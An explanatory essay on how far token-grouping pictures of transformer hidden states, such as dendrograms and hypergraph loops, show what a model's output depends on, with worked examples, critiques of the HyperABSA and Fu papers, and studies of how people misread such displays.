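# How far token-grouping pictures show what a neural model relies on

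## What a token-grouping picture is and what trusting it would mean

A token-grouping picture shows which words in a text a neural network represents in similar ways. To make one, an analyst runs the text through a trained model, which computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. The analyst then measures how similar these vectors are and draws words with similar vectors together as clusters, as loops around sets of words, or as a tree. These pictures are appealing because related words often appear side by side and the whole can look like a diagram of the sentence's grammar. It is a separate and much harder question whether the model's answer depends on these groups.

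### From words to an output

Most of the models in question are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a fixed vector for each token and revises these vectors in a series of layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token position at one layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes these revisions as additions, so that, apart from some rescaling, the hidden state at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added at that position.

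Attention and multi-layer perceptrons do the adding. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a score for every position it can draw on, turns the scores into shares that sum to 1, and adds a mixture of material from those positions in those shares. The shares are the attention weights. If "good" has an attention weight of 0.6 on "not", six tenths of the mixture that this head adds at "good" comes from the position of "not". A multi-layer perceptron transforms each position by itself.

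After a few layers, the hidden state at "good" contains information from other positions as well as from the word itself. A picture that labels this vector "good" gives the position it came from, which is not quite the same as its content.

At the top of the model, a readout turns hidden states into an output. *VISIT* (2023), a paper on visualising the flow of information in transformers, describes the usual readout for a model like GPT-2. The last token's final hidden state is normalised and multiplied by a matrix to give one score for every item in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Many text classifiers similarly feed a small classifier the final hidden state of a class token, a special marker in the text. Both designs read only one position, so the other tokens can affect that output through earlier layers but not through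 their final-layer hidden states. An analyst who clusters the final layer of such a model is mostly drawing vectors that the readout does not use.

### Building a picture by hand

Suppose each word in the sentence "The film was not good" is one token. The analyst picks a layer and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of hidden states. For vectors *a* and *b* this is *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Here is an invented set of results.

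| | The | film | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| film | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| was | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| good | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |

Agglomerative clustering turns this table into a tree. It starts with every word as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two words here is 1 minus their similarity. "Not" and "good" are closest, so they merge first, at a distance of 0.20, and "The" and "film" merge next, at 0.30.

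To go further the procedure needs a rule for the distance between clusters, which statisticians call the linkage. Single linkage takes the distance between the two nearest members. "Was" lies 0.40 from "not" and 0.45 from "The", so it joins "not good" at 0.40. The two clusters that remain merge at 0.45, the distance between "The" and "was". The record of these merges is the dendrogram:

```
The   ------------------------------+
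                                    |--------------+
film  ------------------------------+              |


|---
was   ----------------------------------------+    |


|----+
not   --------------------+                   |
                          |-------------------+
good  --------------------+
      0         0.10      0.20      0.30      0.40 0.45
```

To get groups out of the tree, the analyst cuts it at some distance and keeps only the merges below the cut. A cut at 0.35 leaves three clusters: "The film", "was" and "not good". A cut at 0.42 leaves two, "The film" and "was not good".

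Each cluster can then become a hyperedge, which is like an edge in an ordinary graph except that it can join any number of nodes instead of two. A hyperedge is usually drawn as a loop around its members and stored as a column of zeros and ones, with a one for each word inside. Hyperedges in general may overlap, but those from a cut cannot, because the cut assigns every word to exactly one cluster. If "not" belongs with "was" for one reason and with "good" for another, the picture cannot show the two groupings separately. The loops also leave out the merge distances, so the loop around "not good", which merged at 0.20, looks the same as the loop around "The film", which merged at 0.30.

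The left-to-right order of a dendrogram's leaves (top to bottom in the sideways drawing above) can also mislead. The two branches at each merge can swap places without changing the tree, so five words, which make four merges, have 2⁴ = 16 equally correct orders. The order above matches the sentence. Another correct order is "film, The, good, not, was", which puts "The" next to "good", the least similar pair in the table. Software may pick an order by some sensible rule, but the clustering itself determines only which words share a branch and at what distance the branches meet. That distance can differ from the distance between two particular words. For example, "The" and "good" meet at 0.45 in the tree but are 0.80 apart in the table.

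The analyst made a choice at nearly every step. Another layer would have given different vectors, and Euclidean distance would have taken the vectors' lengths into account. Average linkage, which uses the mean distance over all pairs of members, would have grouped "was" with "The film" (0.475 away) instead of "not good" (0.50 away). The analyst also chose the cut height and which tokens to leave out.

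Published pictures differ on these points. *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models* (Fu, 2026) draws trees from the last layer with cosine similarity and single linkage, drops punctuation and padding, and keeps the class token. *From Graphs to Hypergraphs* (Kashyap, Amit and colleagues, 2025) uses Ward linkage, which favours merges that keep clusters compact, on Euclidean distances between vectors scaled to length 1. It keeps the special tokens and chooses the cut separately for each sentence. Neither method is a mistake, but a reader who does not know which method was used cannot tell how much of the picture comes from the model.

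### Three readings of the same picture

Suppose a film-review classifier labels the sentence "negative", and the picture shows "not" and "good" in one group. A reader could interpret this grouping in three ways.

The most modest claim, an arrangement claim, is that the vectors for "not" and "good" lie close together at this layer, under this measure. The evidence is the similarity table, which anyone with the model can recompute. Repeating the clustering with other reasonable settings shows whether the group still appears. To claim that the vectors are unusually close, the analyst also needs a comparison, such as the typical similarity of two random words at the same layer.

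An information claim goes further and holds that the arrangement carries information about the task, for instance that one could predict the sentiment of a review from the way its words group. To support this claim, the analyst needs many sentences with known labels, rather than a single sentence, and a test on sentences held back from the fitting. The standard tool is a probe, a second classifier that predicts some property from the model's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's score depends on its design and dataset as well as on the model under study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that hidden states have so many dimensions that a probe runs a considerable risk of finding spurious correlations.

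The reliance claim, which is what most people want from an explanation, is that the output depends on the grouping, so the classifier would have given a different output if "not" and "good" had not been grouped together. Similarity measurements and probe scores alone can't establish this. Testing it requires changing the grouping, keeping as much else as possible the same, and looking at the output.

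Inputs can be grouped by information that a network computes exactly but does not use for its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives three whole numbers *i*, *j* and *k* and computes three internal values: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the middle value. Probes recover *i* + *j* perfectly from the first value and *k* perfectly from the last, but neither value affects the output. If we group inputs by the first value, (2, 3, 0) and (1, 4, 9) fall together because both give 5, yet the network outputs 5 for the first input and 14 for the second.

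Philosophers have made the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports two conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a model represents something. The model's activations must carry information about the thing, and the model must use that information to perform its task. A grouping picture gives evidence about the first condition at most.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observation supports claims about association, and intervention supports claims about a change's average effect over a set of inputs. Claims about what would have happened in one particular case require still more evidence. The paper's running example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a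 researcher may say that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that the intervention has this effect under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* mechanism of refusal.

Their scheme is awkward to apply to grouping pictures, because a picture usually shows one sentence and so leads readers to draw a conclusion about one case. Researchers can rerun the same sentence with one vector altered, which gives them an advantage over doctors, who cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The rerun shows what that alteration does to that sentence, but not what untried alterations would do.

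A convincing test of the reliance claim must also separate the effect of the group from the effects of its individual words. Deleting "not" from the sentence may well switch the classifier's output to "positive". This would be good evidence that the output depends on "not", but poor evidence that it depends on "not" and "good" being *grouped*, since a model that handled every word separately could react in the same way. The test should also compare the result with that for a matched random group, a random set of words of the same size and, where possible, of similar position and word type.

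Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, reach a similar verdict about clustering in general, though they mean grouping whole inputs or activations, not the words in one sentence. They credit clustering with simplifying and with being falsifiable, since one can check how well the clusters predict the model's behaviour. But they think it gives no account of the causal steps that lead to the output. That seems right, and it suggests using the token-grouping picture as a source of hypotheses, the same restricted use that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends for probes.

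### Faithfulness, plausibility and matters of degree

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. A grouping picture is faithful to the extent that its groups match what the model's output depends on.

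An explanation can be convincing without reflecting how the model worked at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users soon do better at their task because they learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. In a more worrying case of theirs, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is persuasive but false.

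A grouping picture can look right simply because it matches the reader's knowledge of English. Any English speaker expects "not" to go with "good", so a tree that joins them looks right whatever the classifier did with the pair. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgements of quality. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

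They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Every method would therefore fail a strict test, so such a test can't show which are worth using. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, groups might matter a good deal in short reviews with a negation and hardly at all in long ones, and both findings would be useful.

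How much counts as "a good deal" depends on the choice of scale, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They take three published measures of faithfulness, two of them deletion scores, and prove that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general requirement leaves open which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Their proofs concern explanations that score or select input words, and a dendrogram does neither. Measuring how faithful a tree is therefore requires first stating what the tree implies about the output, a step that is easy to skip.

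### Groups drawn afterwards and groups inside the model

Fu's trees are made by clustering the hidden states of trained models after the computation is over, so drawing them doesn't affect the outputs. Such a picture doesn't by itself support the claim that the model relies on the groups. The model may or may not do something that corresponds to them.

HyperABSA is different because clustering is a step in its computation. Kashyap and colleagues built the system to judge a sentence's sentiment towards a named aspect, such as the food or the service in a restaurant review. It groups the token vectors, makes one vector for each group, averages the group vectors and passes the average to a classifier. A different grouping would generally change the classifier's input. These groups therefore lie on the path from input to output, which is an advantage over a picture drawn afterwards.

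The advantage is limited. The groups lie on the path to the output, but even a correct drawing of them doesn't show how much the output would change if each group changed. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating every claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as unproven until it has passed the same tests as any other explanation.

HyperABSA gives every group an equal share in the average, whether it holds one word or six. With *m* groups, the score for a class is a constant plus (1/*m*) times the sum of *w·g* over the groups, where *g* is a group's vector and *w* is the classifier's weight vector for that class. Groups can still affect the score by different amounts. Suppose the three groups "The film", "was" and "not good" give values of *w·g* for the class "negative" of 0.3, 0 and 2.7. The average is 1.0, and "not good" contributes 0.9 of it. Within that group, attention weights determine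 how much of the vector comes from "not" and how much from "good". The hypergraph drawing shows the three groups as identical loops. The loops could be drawn thicker in proportion to what each group adds to the score, but the clustering does not provide those amounts, because they depend on attention and classifier weights applied only after the groups are formed.

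## Reading the pictures by eye

Kashyap and colleagues and Fu both offer their pictures as evidence about the models behind them. This evidence is mostly their own judgment that the groups look sensible. HyperABSA is easier to check because it also reports scores for versions of the system trained with random groups and with no groups.

### How HyperABSA forms its groups

In the main experiments, HyperABSA takes its hidden states from RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. It clusters them with Ward linkage, which at each step makes the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between tokens and the centres of their clusters. Merging clusters of *p* and *q* tokens whose centres are a distance *d* apart adds *pq*/(*p* + *q*) · *d*². Joining a lone token to a cluster of five adds 0.83*d*², while joining two clusters of five adds 2.5*d*². When the distances are equal, Ward linkage therefore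 joins a lone token to a cluster before it joins two larger clusters.

To decide where to cut the tree, Kashyap and colleagues look for a sharp bend in the sequence of merge distances δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on. Within a window of the last merges they compute the second difference κⱼ = δⱼ₊₂ − 2δⱼ₊₁ + δⱼ, which is large where the distances suddenly start to climb faster, and they take the δⱼ with the largest κⱼ as a candidate cut. They also compute a fallback, which is the mean of the distances in the window plus λ times their standard deviation. If the window holds more than three merges, their formula cuts at the lower of the two values. Otherwise it uses the fallback. (Their prose also uses the fallback alone when the bend is faint, which the formula does not.)

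Suppose six tokens merge at distances of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90, and the window covers all five merges. The largest second difference is 0.90 − 0.70 + 0.30 = 0.50, at δ₃, so the cut falls at 0.30 and leaves three clusters if the merge at exactly 0.30 is kept. A person looking at the tree would probably cut in the wide gap between 0.35 and 0.90 and get two clusters. The fallback with λ = 1 cuts at about 0.65, which also gives two. The loops differ only because of the cutting rule, since the vectors and the tree are the same in every case.

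The paper also varies λ and reports that accuracy rises slightly until λ reaches about 0.5 to 1.0. It explains this by saying that a small λ merges too aggressively and lumps distinct opinions together. But under the formula, a small λ lowers the cut, which undoes merges and leaves more and smaller groups. The explanation must therefore be wrong, though the accuracy curve may well be right. Counting the groups would have shown the problem.

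Wherever the cut falls, every hyperedge has the same weight in the average that goes to the classifier. The authors list five sentences with their hyperedges. One of these sentences, about a power cord, has four hyperedges, including one that contains only the full stop and the separator token that marks the end of the text. This pair gets a quarter of the weight, as much as the eight-token group that includes "good battery life", so a reader who skips the punctuation loop misses a quarter of the classifier's input. The equal weighting isn't necessarily a flaw, because the hidden state at a full stop also carries information from the rest of the sentence.

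### The showcase sentence

The authors analyse one sentence at length, from a restaurant review. The reviewer writes that "service is good although a bit in your face", that staff asked every five minutes whether the food was ok, and that this was better than being ignored. The correct labels are positive for "service" and neutral for "food".

Kashyap and colleagues describe three hyperedges. The first groups "bit", "face", "asked" and "ignored", which they interpret as discomfort with intrusive service. The second groups "service", "good", "food", "ok" and "better", which they interpret as positive sentiment about the service and the food. The third groups "every", "five" and "mins", an expression of time. They conclude that the model has organised the tokens into coherent structures without a grammar.

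The groups look coherent, but one hyperedge contains both "service" and "food", which need different labels. It also contains "good" and "ok", the two words an English speaker would use to explain the difference. Someone who saw only the hyperedges would have to give both aspects the same label. If the picture had grouped "service" with "good" and "food" with "ok", it would have looked like an even better explanation. It is hard to say which grouping the authors would have counted as a failure.

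It is also unclear which prediction the drawing is meant to explain. HyperABSA makes a separate prediction for each aspect, but neither the caption nor the discussion names the aspect used for the figure. The equations don't help, because they have no term for the aspect. Taken literally, they give "service" and "food" in the same sentence the same groups, the same average and therefore the same prediction.

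The authors most likely add the aspect to the input text. In four of their five listed examples, the aspect word occurs more often in the hyperedges than in the sentence, as expected if a copy of it were added to the end of the input. The hidden states would then change with the aspect, and the groups may change too, so explaining both labels would take two pictures. If both pictures had the same loops, the difference between the labels would have to come from the vectors inside the loops, which the pictures don't show.

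The listed hyperedges appear to illustrate a weaker version of the system than the one with the best scores. They contain word pieces in the style of BERT, while the headline results come from RoBERTa, a newer model. On laptop reviews, the system's accuracy is 79.69% with BERT and 83.44% with RoBERTa.

### HyperABSA's own controls

Kashyap and colleagues trained and tested the system with several other ways of grouping tokens. The table shows their results in per cent on two standard datasets, Lap14 (laptop reviews) and Rest14 (restaurant reviews). The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

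| Grouping | Lap14 accuracy | Lap14 F1 | Rest14 accuracy | Rest14 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperABSA's clusters | 83.44 | 80.60 | 87.77 | 82.76 |
| K-means clusters | 81.71 | 80.67 | 85.28 | 81.26 |
| Gaussian mixture clusters | 81.40 | 78.29 | 88.12 | 80.42 |
| No clustering | 81.81 | 78.87 | 84.29 | 80.32 |
| Random groups | 81.25 | 78.50 | 83.39 | 80.06 |
| DBSCAN clusters | 47.30 | 27.86 | 52.87 | 47.92 |

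HyperABSA's clusters beat random groups by 2.19 points of accuracy on laptops and 4.38 on restaurants, and they beat no clustering by 1.63 and 3.48, which is some evidence that training with these clusters helps. But a bad grouping can greatly reduce accuracy, as happened with DBSCAN, a method that can leave many tokens outside every cluster.

Most of HyperABSA's accuracy doesn't depend on sensible groups. On the laptop data, the version with random groups beats every competing system in the paper's main comparison, the best of which reaches 80.31%. On the restaurant data, the best competitor reaches 86.45%, and HyperABSA needs good clusters to beat it, though clusters from a Gaussian mixture give even higher accuracy than its own.

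The authors say that k-means, Gaussian mixtures and random groups mostly differ by only about 0.1, and conclude that the approach is robust to minor variations in clustering. The restaurant scores don't fit this description, since they range from 83.39 to 88.12. If the description were accurate, it would count against the picture, because a system that works equally well with random groups doesn't need meaningful ones.

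They also measured how compact the clusters are, using the silhouette score. For each token, the score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the mean distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* is the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, and a negative score means that tokens tend to lie closer to another cluster than to their own. The mean is 0.42 for HyperABSA, 0.33 for a hybrid based on k-means and −0.23 for random groups. A second index of cluster separation ranks the three in the same order. These results support the arrangement claim from the previous section, but they are unsurprising because Ward linkage builds compact clusters, which have high silhouette scores. Compactness and performance are only loosely connected here, since a very large difference in silhouette accompanies a difference of two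 to four points in accuracy.

In another experiment, they kept the clustering and changed only the rule for cutting the tree. They tried seven alternatives to the full rule, including the fallback alone and several fixed settings. All seven scored worse than random groups on laptops, with scores from 77.03% to 79.68%, and four of the seven did on restaurants. Either the exact height of the cut matters more than whether the groups make sense, or scores vary by several points between training runs.

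The published figures are not enough to tell which. Kashyap and colleagues mention repeating runs with different random seeds only for a separate experiment on the gap between training and test performance, and there they give averages without any measure of spread. An accuracy of 85% measured on 1,000 test items has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of items alone. The 1.63-point advantage over no clustering on the laptop dataset is not much larger. They give no results with random groups or without clustering for MAMS, their third dataset.

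Their comparison of linkage rules has the same weakness. With Euclidean distance, accuracy on laptops is 81.45% for single linkage, 82.56% for complete linkage (which uses the distance between the two farthest members) and 83.44% for Ward. They credit Ward with "interpretable and sentiment-aligned hyperedges", but they measured accuracy instead. Removing common function words such as "is" and "the" before clustering has a much bigger effect. It lowers accuracy on laptops to 75.16%, a loss nearly four times that from random grouping. These words hardly figure in their account of the showcase sentence. Two results in these tables may be copying errors. The accuracy and F1 for average linkage on Rest14 are identical to those for Ward on Lap14, and the scores without function words are the same for Lap14 and MAMS.

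These comparisons use scores averaged over a whole test set, and each version of the system was trained separately. A model trained with random groups can adapt to them, so the scores measure how useful a grouping method is to a model that has adapted to it. They don't show what the trained HyperABSA would predict for "food" in the showcase sentence if "food" were in a different hyperedge.

The authors report no such experiment, though it would be easy to run. The groups are stored as a table of zeros and ones, so a researcher could keep the trained weights and hidden states fixed, swap "food" with a word from another hyperedge, and record the new prediction. The swap would leave the number and sizes of the groups unchanged. Repeating it with many pairs of words would show whether moving "food" affects the prediction more than moving other words does.

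The paper's limitations section acknowledges that graphs built from grammatical or semantic relations have edges with a clear meaning, while hypergraphs "lack this clarity", which makes it harder to interpret the system and analyse its errors. The appendix nonetheless concludes that the hypergraph reveals how the model organises the relationships among tokens. The results above are more consistent with the limitation than with this conclusion.

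### Fu's trees and the "root cause"

Fu uses dendrograms to support the theory that a transformer performs a kind of probabilistic inference. In this theory, a hidden variable generates each token, and the hidden variables trace back through an unknown hierarchy to a single root cause. Fu reasons that if the theory is right, it should be possible to recover this hierarchy from the model's output vectors.

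Fu clustered the last-layer hidden states of film reviews and posts from X in four models: a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of tweets; DistilBERT, a small general-purpose encoder; and two embedding models, BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding, which turn texts into vectors for purposes such as search. Fu observed that compounds and phrases such as "like-minded" and "cleaned up" merge early, then merge with related words to form a hierarchy, and that some pronouns are neighbours of the words they refer to. The class token merges last, which Fu takes to mean that transformers "recognize it as the root cause".

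The late merge has a simpler explanation. Under single linkage, a lone token joins the tree at its distance from its nearest neighbour, so the class token merges last whenever it is farther from its nearest word than any of the links that join the words to each other. Any token with a vector sufficiently unlike the others would also merge last, whatever the reason for the difference, and special tokens often have unusual vectors.

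Fu removed the end-of-text marker before clustering, so the class token is the only special token left in the tree. If the marker would also have merged late, "root cause" is the wrong name for what the two tokens have in common. Leaving the marker in would have tested this without extra work.

The choice of linkage probably contributes too. In HyperABSA's trees, which use Ward linkage, the class token shares a hyperedge with ordinary words in four of the five listed sentences. This fits Ward's tendency to absorb stray tokens, though the models and training also differ. Kashyap and colleagues take the class token's presence in these groups as a sign that it anchors the global context. The other paper finds the class token far from the words, yet also treats its position as evidence of a special role.

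Only one of Fu's four models is a sentiment classifier. DistilBERT was not fine-tuned for classification, so its class token has no label to represent, and Qwen3-Embedding has no class token. If the root cause is a property of the text and unrelated to labels, Fu would still need to explain why its vector should point away from the word vectors. Fu's derivation gives no reason for this, because in its final form every variable is connected to every other and the root cause is just one of them. One could just as well expect the vector for a cause of all the words to resemble the vectors for those words.

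The other observations also lack a comparison. Agglomerative clustering produces a hierarchy from any set of vectors, so finding one is not evidence for the theory. *Interactive Exploration of Large Dendrograms with Prototypes* (2022) repeats a warning that a dendrogram of high-dimensional data can show structure created by the clustering method even when the data have no real clusters. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012) cites simulations in which single linkage, the rule Fu uses, was highly sensitive to noise. It would help to know whether Fu's trees stay the same when the vectors change slightly.

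"Cleaned" and "up" are next to each other in the text, and adjacent words share much of their context whether or not they form a phrase. The right comparison is with adjacent words that don't belong together. For the pronouns, Fu would need to count how often the closest noun is the one the pronoun refers to and how often it is another noun. If "neighbours" means neighbouring leaves in the drawing, the observation is weaker still, because the leaves of a 20-word tree can be drawn in more than half a million equally correct orders. Fu gives no counts for any of the patterns.

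Fu calls the empirical findings strongly supportive but also says that future work should make the theory quantitatively testable. Fu suggests training transformers on artificial data generated from a known graph and checking whether the attention maps match that graph. Researchers could also check whether the quantity that each layer should improve under the theory does improve from layer to layer, or build new architectures on the theory's principles. These would be useful tests of the theory, but they don't test the dendrograms. The artificial data could be used for that too. If some datasets had a root cause and others didn't, the class token should merge last only in models trained on datasets with a root cause.

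### Patterns that change with the data

An obvious control for both papers would be to mix the model's groups with random ones and ask people, without telling them which is which, to say what each group has in common. People are good at finding a common theme, even in groups that no model produced. For example, the words "asked", "food", "mins" and "ignored" from HyperABSA's showcase sentence are easy to label "waiting for a meal", although no clustering grouped them together.

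One such experiment used groups of whole sentences. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without fine-tuning and kept the final hidden state of the class token, a vector of 768 numbers. They call each position in this vector a neuron. For a given neuron, they looked for what the ten sentences with the highest values in a dataset had in common. The sentences came from Quora questions, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

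Neuron 221 is their main example. In the Quora dataset, its top sentences are questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they are about historical events and begin with a date. In the novels, they are about someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron detects. The researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

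They also compared neurons with random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with random weights, and with random sets of sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top-ranked or random. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), 27 of 33 random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%).

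The low figure for random sentences shows that the annotators weren't inventing everything, and that sentences with high values on the same neuron do resemble one another. But this resemblance isn't specific to individual neurons, since random directions, which mix all the neurons arbitrarily, look just as meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to local coherence, meaning that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the top sentences in almost any direction tend to include similar ones. They also found that each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, which would explain why the pattern changes from one dataset to the next.

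Annotators also imagine some patterns. In another 11 of the 29 random sets, only one of the two annotators found a pattern, so at least one person saw something in more than half of the random sets. The six annotators also varied widely, finding between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set on average.

The study also found some patterns that may not be illusions. In 1.9% of pairings between a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rises or falls steadily as the neuron's activation increases, in all four datasets. Chance alone would produce a steady trend about 1.7% of the time in a single dataset, and far less often in all four. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) defends its own work on neurons that predict a particular next token by arguing that a pattern deserves more trust if it holds across varied data. The paper concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron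 responds most strongly only in one kind of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues grouped sentences by their class tokens, while a token-grouping picture groups the words of one sentence, so their percentages don't apply to these pictures. The same mechanism still applies, at least in part. If a model gives related words similar vectors, almost any method that groups similar vectors will produce groups that look meaningful, whether or not the model uses them as groups. A picture of one sentence also rests on far less data than the smallest of their four datasets, which had 58,645 sentences.

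### How readers interpret displays of words

Readers can misread even a faithful picture. The closest experiments concern highlighted text, where a stronger colour behind a word means that the word influenced the model more. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short, highlighted English reviews and asked them to rate how important one word in each was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The highlights were random, so the researchers could use a statistical model to separate the effect of the colour from the effects of everything else.

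Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people largely read what the display showed. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. They were higher in short sentences and increased over the course of the session. Words with strong positive or negative meanings got higher ratings than their colour justified, which suggests that participants were partly reporting what they personally found important. One participant saw a full stop highlighted in red, couldn't see why it would matter, and rated it 3.

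The researchers repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers who believed the model was checking facts, and then with 60 participants who saw highlights from integrated gradients, a real explanation method. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. The effect of positive and negative meaning appeared in the first study but not in the one with real highlights, so this effect is less certain.

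They also tested two remedies. Bar charts above the words removed the effect of word length but left most other distortions. Adjusting the colours in advance removed the drift over the session but introduced a different distortion by word length. Drawings with loops share some features with highlighted text, since a long word takes up more space inside its loop, but none of these studies showed participants loops or trees.

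A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the highlight on one word changes how important people think the word next to it is. Using 150 sentences from Wikipedia, it showed random highlights to 64 crowdworkers and highlights from SHAP, another explanation method, to 36. With random highlights, a stronger colour on one word made the word to its right seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York", and less important if they didn't.

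People evidently combine words into phrases even when the display scores each word separately, which is a reason to be cautious about a picture that groups the words for them.

The details of the effect are less certain. With SHAP highlights, the effect came from the right-hand neighbour within a phrase, and its direction depended on the word's own colour. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as a proof of existence for English text and English-speaking crowdworkers.

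*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports interviews with eight people who saw the words that a model uses to detect fake reviews. When they saw only the words, all eight were confused. They tried to work out why the words mattered, and when they couldn't, they either ignored the highlights or made up explanations with no basis in the model's behaviour. The researchers then added descriptions, written by a language model, of the language patterns that might lie behind the words. Participants began to reason about patterns and felt that they now had a reason for the prediction. But the descriptions were conjectures, and a plausible explanation can give people that feeling whether or not it is faithful to the model.

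*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) also concerns fake reviews and found that the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, though a few liked its efficiency. Participants asked for fewer highlights, with notes on why those words mattered, and some wanted highlights combined with a written explanation. These opinions are useful to designers, but they don't measure whether the highlighting helped participants understand the model. A picture with named groups would probably meet some of their requests, though the person who drew it would still choose the names.

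The layout of a diagram can also mislead readers. *Improved Visual Saliency of Graph Clusters with Orderable Node-Link Layouts* (2024) tested how well people see clusters in networks drawn as points and lines. It found that the best layout depends on the type of cluster, and that the common force-directed layouts, which place points as if springs connected them, can give a wrong impression of the clusters. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviewed how expert analysts use two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data. It found that they commonly interpret the distances between clusters even when the method doesn't preserve those distances. Readers could make the same mistake with hyperedges if they assume that two loops drawn side by side are more alike than two drawn far apart.

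Trees are harder to read than they look. Biology teachers have long seen this with evolutionary trees, where, as in dendrograms, the branches at any fork can be swapped without changing what the tree means. *Thinking on your feet*, a study of ways to teach these trees, notes that many students struggle with the mental rotation needed to see which species are related. *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* adds that examples with three or four tips hide the difficulty, and that even some experienced evolutionary biologists find it hard to tell whether two larger drawings show the same tree. A dendrogram of a film review has a tip for nearly every word, so its readers are likely to face the same difficulty.

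## What mathematics says about similarity, clustering and attention

Even a correct reading of a dendrogram shows only which of the model's vectors lie close together. Three made-up vectors are enough to show that this closeness can reveal little about the output.

### Similar vectors, opposite effects

Suppose three tokens have the hidden states *a* = (10, 1), *b* = (10, −1) and *c* = (1, 1), and the readout is the sum of their second coordinates. Then *a* and *c* each raise the output by 1, and *b* lowers it by 1. The cosine similarity of *a* and *b* is (100 − 1)/101 = 0.98, because their first coordinates, which don't affect the output, are large and equal. For *a* and *c* it is 11/(√101 · √2) = 0.77. A clustering program therefore groups *a* with *b*, which has the opposite effect on the output, and leaves out *c*, which has the same effect as *a*.

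Dividing every first coordinate by 10 changes no output, because the readout ignores that coordinate. But *a* is now (1, 1) and *b* is (1, −1), which are perpendicular, and the nearest neighbour of *a* is *c*.

| Pair | Effects on the output | Cosine | Cosine after the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | opposite | 0.98 | 0 |
| *a* and *c* | equal | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *b* and *c* | opposite | 0.63 | −0.63 |

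The trick also works without an unused coordinate. Suppose the readout multiplies a hidden state *h* by a weight matrix *W*. For any invertible matrix *M*, replacing *h* with *Mh* and *W* with *WM*⁻¹ gives the same output, because *WM*⁻¹*Mh* = *Wh*. If a sentence has fewer tokens than its vectors have dimensions, the vectors are usually linearly independent, and a suitable *M* can turn them into any other linearly independent set of the same size. So for any tree over the tokens of "The film was not good", some set of weights would produce that tree and exactly the original outputs, as long as the earlier layers can compute *Mh*.

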